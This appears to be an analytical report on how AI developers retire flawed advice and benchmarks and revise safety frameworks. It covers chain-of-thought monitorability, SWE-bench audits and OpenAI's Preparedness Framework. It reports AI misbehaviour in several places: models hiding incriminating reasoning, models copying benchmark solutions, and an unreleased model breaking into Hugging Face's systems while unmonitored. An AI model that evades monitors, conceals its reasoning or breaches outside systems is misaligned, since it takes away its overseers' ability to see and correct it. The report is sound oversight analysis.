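Only part of the 2023 advice seems outdated. Developers can still train a reward model on individual steps and use it to choose the best solution, since this leaves the solver's reasoning unchanged. Whether to reward a reasoning model for correct steps is an open question, and a developer who tries it should measure monitorability before and after. The general claim that rewarding approved reasoning is inherently safer no longer holds, because the reasoning could come to look better without the model's decisions improving as much.

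Nothing in the 2025 paper suggests that the mathematics results were wrong. The main change was the arrival of reasoning models, which gave developers a new reason to leave some text ungraded.

A rule against ever training on reasoning would also be too broad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training explicitly for monitorability made models' reasoning easier to monitor, whether or not their monitorability had previously declined. The researchers don't yet know how well the gains would survive further training or attempts to evade a monitor. If the result holds up, developers will need to consider what the training rewards as well as whether it is applied to the reasoning.

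### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI has followed much of the 2025 advice on measurement. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) then released code for scoring the results and most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its GPT-6 Astra model called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" but reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes weak control as reassuring, so Astra's greater control is bad news for monitoring. OpenAI concluded that it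 also needs ways to check a model's alignment without reading its reasoning.

The overview does not state whether OpenAI rewarded or penalised Astra's reasoning during training, so readers can't tell from it whether monitorability fell because of how OpenAI trained the model or because the model became more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 states that, during reinforcement learning, the company neither rewarded nor penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic added this statement on 5 December 2025. The card's change log describes it as continuing a practice of "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". That description is too broad because, according to the card, Anthropic used some reasoning text from earlier models as training examples before reinforcement learning.

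Anthropic has also accidentally broken its own rule. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, collects the company's disclosures in its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward depend on the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable check for such errors in a couple of weeks.

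The accidents' effect on the models is uncertain. The post includes a guess that they mattered less than ordinary training on Claude's answers, because Claude does not sharply separate its answers from its reasoning. If so, a developer could obey a rule against rewarding reasoning and still make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic relied little on monitorability when it assessed its models' risks, which limits the damage to that assessment. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives another reason not to rely on monitorability, reporting that the model's reasoning about being graded is "not always verbalized".

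### The 2023 announcement has no notice

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's announcement had no notice and no link to the later advice. It opened with the same claim as in April 2024, that training a model to produce reasoning people endorse has "an important alignment benefit". A developer who found the page through a search could follow it without learning that this training might make the model harder to monitor.

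OpenAI handles newer documents better. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated change log, which the company used on 9 September to explain changes to the alignment section. The 2023 announcement would benefit from a similar entry.

Schulman and Sutskever had moved to other companies by July 2025, but Baker was still at OpenAI, so at least one person there knew both papers well.

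OpenAI could add a dated note to the announcement's paragraphs on alignment, explaining that the experiment did not test the claimed safety benefits and linking to the 2025 warning. Withdrawing the whole announcement would be a mistake, because readers might conclude that the mathematics results had failed.

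## How is a flawed test of AI models retired?

A company that judges a model's risks partly by its test scores needs to stop using a test when the scores become misleading and tell others who adopted it. OpenAI explained in detail why it gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. But it did not add a notice to the page that had promoted the benchmark, and the replacement it recommended also had faulty tests.

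### How SWE-bench works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before programmers resolved the report, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else.

The projects' own programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix. In one problem, a solution had to produce a warning whose exact wording was not in the report. OpenAI concluded that such faults made models look less capable than they were, which is dangerous in a test meant to detect when a model can act on its own.

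OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators made a cleaner version of the benchmark. They had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and discarded any problem in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI said the new version "supersedes" the original.

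### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

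- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests that checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- 5.1% had other faults.

To check for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over up to 15 turns about what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so nobody can correct published scores for the effect.

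The same problem can have both narrow tests, which lower a model's score, and leaked answers, which raise it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized which software version introduced it.

### 82 faulty problems, not 297

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That would be 297 of the 500 problems, but OpenAI's percentage applies only to the 138 it audited:

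138 × 0.594 ≈ 82 problems

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of the benchmark

The 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to review problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests were most likely. The Decoder's version also conflicts with the scores. If 59.4% of all the problems rejected correct solutions, a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 41%, yet the best score was 80.9%. If 82 problems did so, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which helps explain why progress had slowed.

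The true number of faulty problems is probably higher than 82. The o3 model consistently solved the problems that OpenAI did not audit, so the tests for those problems accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a tool called SWE-ABS that adds stronger tests to the benchmark. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the 30 top-ranked systems, and all 30 systems changed rank.

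### What the February notice left out

OpenAI's February post gives a date, two reasons, the method behind each finding and several worked examples. It also names an alternative directly below the headline. Most of the withdrawals in medicine and government described earlier came with less explanation.

However, the post doesn't list the 82 faulty problems, so researchers can't use it to rescore old results. It also doesn't discuss whether OpenAI needed to revisit any earlier judgement about a model's risk. A wrong score would not necessarily have changed a decision, because the benchmark was only one of several signs that OpenAI used.

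By 10 June, OpenAI had still not added a notice to the 2024 announcement, although it had edited that page before, in February 2025. The benchmark's web page also had no notice in June and still offered the 500 problems for "reliable evaluation". The researchers who run that page don't have to agree with OpenAI, but they could at least have mentioned the dispute. In October, *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, still called SWE-bench Verified "the de facto standard" for testing coding agents.

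### The replacement had faulty tests too

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder test. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described it as "contamination-resistant". The test's public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages.

When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, it reported checking for leaked answers and finding fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. It did not report an audit of the tests, although faulty tests were the other reason it had abandoned Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks published the next day, found that the tests often barely checked the required feature. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but the tests supplied an address every time.

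OpenAI later did its own audit, using an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks and then having them reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a broken task, in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

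OpenAI was sensible not to name another replacement when it retracted this recommendation in July, but it did not correct the February post. On 5 December 2026, the line "We recommend SWE-bench Pro" still appeared directly below that post's headline. A reader who found the latest advice on SWE-bench Verified would therefore have been given a recommendation that OpenAI had retracted five months earlier.

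The Decoder suggested in February that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. In July, The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' histories. When the firm replaced it with a different test, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76. This gives some support to the suspicion, since OpenAI had something to gain from the benchmark's decline, but people outside the company had found serious faults in the benchmark before OpenAI did.

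### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Other researchers tried to save the benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose developers collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. *One to More, More to One* (2026) dropped 113 tasks and used the remaining 618. It removed a task only if someone had published specific evidence against it. An independent public audit accounted for 112 of the removed tasks, and OpenAI's audit added one. OpenAI's percentages were enough to discourage people from using the benchmark, but a list of the broken tasks would have made the benchmark easier to repair.

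Scale AI and Reflection AI carried out the most thorough repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that automated audits had flagged. When one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone. They kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

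These repairs and removals affected 480 of the original 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure could also easily be misreported, because it does not mean that two thirds of the tasks were unfair. For 247 of them, the main problem was in the grading software or the environment in which it ran, and another 21 fell under "miscellaneous". The remaining 212 had instructions that gave away or contradicted the tests, or tests that demanded something unstated or checked too little. Those 212 make up 29% of the original tasks, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

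Dan and colleagues also made cheating harder. In an earlier round, a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The new version cuts off internet access except the connection to the model, and grades each solution in a fresh copy of the software.

By the time the researchers finished the repairs, the best models could solve nearly all of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in V2, failing four. The researchers provide a set of 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. V2 can still distinguish between weaker models, but it can't show how much the strongest ones are improving.

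SWE-bench Pro now has several versions, and their scores can't be compared directly. The names are easy to confuse, since SWE-Bench Pro Verified is unrelated to OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Verified. *TestJack* avoids the problem by recording the exact revision of each benchmark it used.

### Epoch AI's "Flawed" label

Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified has a "Flawed" label next to the benchmark's name, so readers will see it before any scores. But the page gives no reason or date for the label, and Epoch AI's general guide to its benchmarks doesn't define it. The page's detailed change log has entries from February and March 2026, but none of them mentions the label.

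The text below the label doesn't fit it well. It still cites Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, which is lower than the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. Epoch AI once described the error rate as "relatively low". A reader can't tell whether the label means Epoch AI has changed its mind about the tests, is worried about leaked answers, or both.

The label did not remove the benchmark from Epoch AI's calculations. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still listed SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks behind its index of model capabilities. This is defensible, because a flawed test can still contain some information about which models are better. For benchmarks with a known error rate, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%:

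adjusted score = raw score ÷ (1 − error rate)

Epoch AI does not state whether it adjusts SWE-bench Verified scores for the benchmark's error rate. If 16.4% of the problems are faulty, dividing a score of 80.9% by the remaining 83.6% would raise it to 96.8%. But this formula is accurate only if models fail every faulty problem, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that should have been almost impossible. The adjustment would therefore give models extra credit for answers they may have memorised.

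### A withdrawal marked on the original page

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier, a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It hoped such tools could help against automated misinformation and cheating in schools. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July and put a notice where readers would find it.

OpenAI kept the original text of its launch page, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), and added a note at the top with the date the tool became unavailable and the reason, "its low rate of accuracy". The note names no alternative, but mentions that OpenAI was researching better methods. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*, the tool's own page showed only a "Page Not Found" message, so users who went there were not told why it had been removed.

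OpenAI had disclosed the classifier's low accuracy at launch, reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the tool performed as it had in that test. It would catch 26 of the AI-written essays and wrongly flag 81 of the others, so about three quarters of the flagged essays would be written by humans. OpenAI had warned people not to use the tool as their main basis for a decision, but a teacher could easily have missed how often a flag would be wrong.

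In the note, OpenAI does not explain why it withdrew the classifier in July when it had published the tool's weaknesses in January, or advise schools to reconsider accusations based on its results. The old text below the note still includes an invitation to try the classifier, but this does little harm because the tool is gone. OpenAI couldn't switch off SWE-bench Verified in the same way because anyone can download it, so a notice on the 2024 page was more important.

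### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

Researchers had proposed a standard procedure before OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark:

| Criterion | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows improvement |
| Contamination | Models have memorised questions or answers |
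| Statistical bias | An uneven mix of answers lets a model do well without the skill, for example by always answering "normal" when looking for rare faults |
| High annotation error rate | Too many of the answers or labels are wrong |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies a problem in a way that no longer matches real use |
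| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time |

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full deprecation from partial deprecation, in which maintainers fix or remove the faulty parts and keep the rest. They suggest partial deprecation for statistical bias and contamination, and full deprecation for obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions. For wrong answers, the choice depends on how many there are. They set no thresholds, so maintainers can't use the framework to decide whether faults in 16% or 30% of a benchmark are too many.

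SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and a high error rate, if faulty tests count as annotation errors. Maintainers could have removed the 82 faulty problems, but deprecating only part of the benchmark would have been difficult because they would also have needed to know which of the other problems each model had memorised. OpenAI was probably right to advise against using the benchmark at all. SWE-bench Pro was easier to repair because its main problem was faulty tasks, which engineers can fix.

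The procedure has three steps:

1. **Assessment.** Someone regularly checks the benchmark against the criteria and decides whether to deprecate all or part of it.
2. **Reporting.** A report gives the reasons, evidence, affected version, timetable and any alternative. It explains how to interpret past results and allows continued use for purposes such as research.
3. **Notification.** The notice should preferably appear wherever the benchmark was first published, and lists of benchmarks should mark it clearly. People who rely on it for important decisions should hear directly.

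The table compares OpenAI's three withdrawals with these requirements.

| | SWE-bench Verified (February 2026) | SWE-bench Pro (July 2026) | Text classifier (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Faulty tests and leaked answers | Faulty tests and instructions | Low accuracy |
| New evidence | Audit of 138 problems and memory tests on three models | Audit of the 731 public tasks | None |
| Alternative | SWE-bench Pro | None | None |
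| Advice on past results | None | "Carefully examine results" | None |
| Notice on the earlier page | None by 10 June 2026 | Earlier page still recommended it on 5 December 2026 | Yes |

A benchmark's creators have often run out of money or moved on, leaving nobody to follow the procedure. San Joaquin and colleagues would let a government agency or industry group act instead. In their example, a university group can no longer maintain a test of whether models help people make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to deprecate the test, waits for a set period and then adds it to a public list. The researchers suggest that the EU's AI Office could keep such a list and require companies to update their documents when a test they used appears on it. A benchmark's creators could appeal, since an outside body might misjudge it.

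As an example, they wrote a fictional report for the original SWE-bench, using the real faults that OpenAI had found. It takes effect in November 2025 and tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that date, OpenAI advised everyone to stop using SWE-bench Verified. Under their framework, a report must name an alternative if one exists, but nobody has to check the alternative against the same seven criteria. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro suggests that this check should be required.

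### From datasets to a status field

The framework builds on *A framework for deprecating datasets*, a 2022 proposal by Luccioni, Corry and colleagues that introduced the idea of a deprecation report and a central repository of deprecated datasets. San Joaquin and colleagues also adopt its advice to plan for a benchmark's retirement when creating it, and to name someone who will answer questions afterwards.

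A benchmark should be easier to retire than a training dataset, because developers can run the replacement on existing models straight away. Models trained on a withdrawn dataset keep what they learned from it unless someone retrains them. In both cases, people can go on using the copies that remain in circulation.

A newer proposal would put the warning next to the scores, so someone looking up a score could see it without visiting the benchmark's own page. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that combines about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The system traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring method, which would help to separate similarly named versions. It also has a field showing whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded.

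The field is voluntary, however. The software collects most other information automatically, but it relies on developers to supply this status and shows nothing if they don't. A blank could mean the benchmark is sound or that nobody has reported its problems. Developers who didn't mark their own pages may not fill in the field either. The system could instead display "status unknown" and the date when someone last checked.

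*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that those who publish rankings be responsible for including audit results, a list of hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset with every leaderboard. The second score would help most with old results, because readers could see how far a model's ranking depended on faulty problems. But it requires someone to publish which problems are faulty, and OpenAI's two audit posts give only percentages and examples.

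## Do AI companies say when they change their own safety rules?

Large AI companies usually announce new versions of their safety rules, and some publish a list of changes, but these lists can omit important changes. OpenAI's list from April 2025 left out several promises it had dropped or loosened, including one about how it tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 OpenAI tightened its safeguards through a series of posts before it had published a new version of the rules. Outsiders also can't confirm that the model a company serves is the one it tested.

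### What the companies promise about updates

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies as of that December. All 12 companies expected to revise their rules, but they made different promises about how often they would do so and what they would tell the public. The table covers six of them, based on the passages METR quotes.

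| Company | How often | What it promises to tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | No interval | The new text before it takes effect, with differences in a change log |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Review at least once a year | Nothing specific |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Update at least once a year, or sooner if the framework looks inadequate | Nothing specific |
| Microsoft | Discussion every six months | Updates as it adopts them, "where appropriate" |
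| Amazon | Review at least once a year | Nothing specific |
| xAI | No interval | Intends to publish updates |

Magic, a company that builds coding models, said it might loosen its rules by raising its danger threshold if public evidence showed that models beyond the threshold could spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. Its board would have to approve the change. Most of the other companies did not specify what evidence would justify a weaker rule.

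A company can promise to review its safety rules without promising to report the result. OpenAI's yearly review was due in April 2026, but in September the company still linked to the April 2025 version. It may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, or it may have missed the review. A dated line confirming the text, like the one NIST adds when it reaffirms a publication, would have settled the question.

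Lawmakers and regulators now ask AI companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give each update a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must give the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification for the change. In practice the developer first decides whether a change is material, so it could choose not to disclose one it considers minor.

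### What OpenAI's change log left out

In a February update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it planned to publish a revised safety framework later that year. It published the new version on 15 April with an announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and a change log of 12 items. OpenAI called these "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

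| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the change log? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four risks that OpenAI tracks | Other policies deal with it | Yes | It does not fit the criteria for severe harm |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Low priority | Yes | Continuous red-teaming is more durable |
| Checking safeguards | Repeat the danger tests on the protected model | Assess each safeguard separately | Yes | The old approach was "flawed" |
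| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on conditions | Yes, as a clarification | Other companies' models affect the overall risk |
| Fine-tuned test versions | Test versions trained for a particular misuse | Depends on the access that attackers are likely to have | Only in general terms | None |
| Timing of tests | Continual, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each release the rules cover, and sometimes earlier | No | None |
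| Outside audits | Independent third parties audit the tests | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | No | None |
| Changes to the framework | Staff present evidence for and against | An advisory group reviews proposals | No | None |

The omission that drew public criticism concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. To learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, testers could train it on virology papers before testing it. This would show what a thief could get out of a stolen copy. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

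Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI tests a version of a model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, and adapts the rest of the testing to the access attackers are likely to have. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what it should do if it plans to let anyone download a model. In the sixth item of the change log, OpenAI says it will "consider a range of techniques" to bring out a model's abilities. Someone who read only that item would probably think testing had become more thorough.

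Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework. His criticism is fair, although OpenAI's rules can still require new tests when it lets customers fine-tune an existing model. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned from one that fell below the "High" danger level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly.

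One argument for the looser rule is that if nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model, testing a fine-tuned version may exaggerate what a user could do with it. But thieves can fine-tune a stolen model. OpenAI could have explained its choice in a sentence or two, and readers could then have judged whether its security was good enough to rule out theft.

Before April 2025, OpenAI staff who wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change. The summary was internal, so the public would not have seen it, but this was the rule most likely to expose a weak reason for a change. OpenAI dropped it without listing the change. The 2023 promise of outside audits had also been loose, because the company's own advisory group decided how often they would happen.

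OpenAI also rewrote the definitions of its highest danger level, "Critical", loosening the one for biological and chemical weapons and tightening the one for computer security. In 2023 a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical weapon would have been Critical. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the level for new kinds of threat and for models that can carry out the whole process of making a weapon themselves. One of the two computer security tests used to require that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but now requires this only in many well-protected systems. The change log explains the general idea behind the new level but mentions neither change, so OpenAI left out a change that made its rules stricter as well as one that made them weaker.

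### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic promised more notice of changes to its safety rules than OpenAI did, and it has also retreated further from its commitments. In February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic announced that change publicly and gave its reasons. Another version took effect on 8 July.

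A developer would have learned far more from reading about these changes than from reading OpenAI's list. Governments, customers and rivals can learn from advance notice and a change log that they can no longer rely on the old promise, but neither limits what a company can give up. METR's comparison still describes version 2.2, but METR labels the page as its December 2025 version, so readers can tell it may be out of date.

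Changes at one company can also affect the rules at others. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its new reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credits Meta's framework for some of its own criteria. A company that borrowed a stricter rule from Anthropic would need to know whether Anthropic had since abandoned it, and why.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework describes how the company will assess the framework, and its own compliance with it, each year. The company's own governance bodies review the assessment and the updated text. The passage on updates does not commit the company to explaining changes to the public. Version 3.0 was in use in December 2025, so a newer version should appear by the end of 2026 if the company keeps its promise of yearly updates.

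Version 3.0 covers "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. Two leading companies looking at similar models therefore disagreed about whether a framework should cover this risk. The reason OpenAI gave was about which harms its document should cover, not a finding that models were unpersuasive.

### Four companies and their promises to pause

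In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or eliminated" promises to stop development when a model came close to a preset danger level. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

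Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The institute has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the grades reflect a particular view of how much safety is enough. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has rewritten a promise.

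Judging by its published rules, OpenAI has weakened but not eliminated its commitment to pause development of models that pose a Critical risk. In 2023, its rule was to develop a model further only if safeguards kept the model's measured risk below Critical. Since April 2025, its rule has been to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and then to apply safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The later rule relies more on the company's judgement.

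In December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. For Anthropic, the February 2026 revision explains most of the difference. Axios does not specify which changes the reviewers had in mind at Google DeepMind and Meta. When METR made its comparison, Meta's framework still committed the company to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

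Axios reports no reply from any of the four, although all had completed the institute's survey. It quotes a response only from Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to download and adapt, because their customers can build in their own safety controls. It also argued that a handful of companies should not decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Neither point addresses the finding about pause commitments.

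### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

Weeks after the index came out, OpenAI did pause some of its work. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in computer security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

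The timeline also draws on OpenAI's posts: a 2026 post on the company's legal obligations, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra*, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, *Securing our frontier model training environment* and *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on how its practices fit Californian and European rules |
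| 7 August | Decided that Astra might be Critical and began monitoring all its use of tools |
| 18 August | Announced stricter isolation, wider monitoring and plans to revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 September | Named Astra as its first Critical model |
| 28 September | Published initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue |
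| 23 October | Described new offline environments for training and testing |
| 18 November | Set out its safeguards for research, use by staff and public release |

According to the August post, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold.

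OpenAI explained why it made these changes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The new monitoring closes that gap. Axios adds that OpenAI described the measures as part of a wider tightening, not simply a response to the breach.

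In April 2025, however, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It instead designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 text, and four weeks later it was still working on a framework for its new practices. The statement was weaker than a promise, but an outsider who relied on it would have been misled.

The delay also makes it hard to check whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The 2025 framework requires a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it does not contain that standard. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while much of the other work remained paused. OpenAI could argue that it did not yet know the model was Critical, or that the new measures were good enough. Readers have no standard published before the decision against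 which to test either argument.

OpenAI's current rules are spread across several documents. OpenAI wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", and it has promised to update its separate governance framework as processes and regulations change. Someone who downloads only the April 2025 Preparedness Framework will miss the stricter monitoring and isolation measures. Axios and Constantin report that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, but OpenAI rewrote much of it in 2025.

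Staffing changes can alter how a framework works without altering its text. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework gave a Preparedness team the job of running tests, forecasting risks and reporting every month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The 2025 version gives the team no named role, so disbanding it would not have required OpenAI to revise the framework or tell anyone.

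### Changes driven by evidence and changes driven by rivals

One way to classify a change is to ask whether the company would have made it without competitors. OpenAI's stricter monitoring passes this test, because the breach and the results from Astra would have been just as worrying. Its 2025 decision to stop judging safeguards by repeating the danger tests on a protected model also passes. A determined attacker may still get past the safeguards on a model that refuses every test question, whatever other companies do.

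OpenAI's provision on rivals exists only because of competition. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other company, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective. These conditions make a silent change less likely. But listing the provision as a clarification was misleading, because the 2023 framework had no similar provision.

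Anthropic's February 2026 revision responded partly to changes in what models can do, but it also made part of the company's commitment depend on what its competitors do. Another company should not treat the revision as evidence that the stronger measures are unnecessary.

It is harder to tell why OpenAI made the unlisted changes of April 2025. OpenAI says in its introduction that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This concern with cost and speed may explain why it stopped promising a test whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI gave no reason for the changes to fine-tuning and audits, and there is no more evidence for a commercial motive than for a scientific one.

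### Is the tested model the one people use?

Under most frameworks, a company tests a model and publishes the results. Readers then need to know whether those results describe the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that significantly alters how a system already in use behaves for its users and that the provider does not disclose publicly. The change may be in the model itself or something around it, such as a safety filter, the developer's standing instructions or the software that decides which model answers a question.

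Nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%, on 29 questions about what each one discloses. The scoring used public documents and ordinary access to the models. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but one set of questions did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
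| Gives models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders trace a model's answer back to the matching safety test | 0 |

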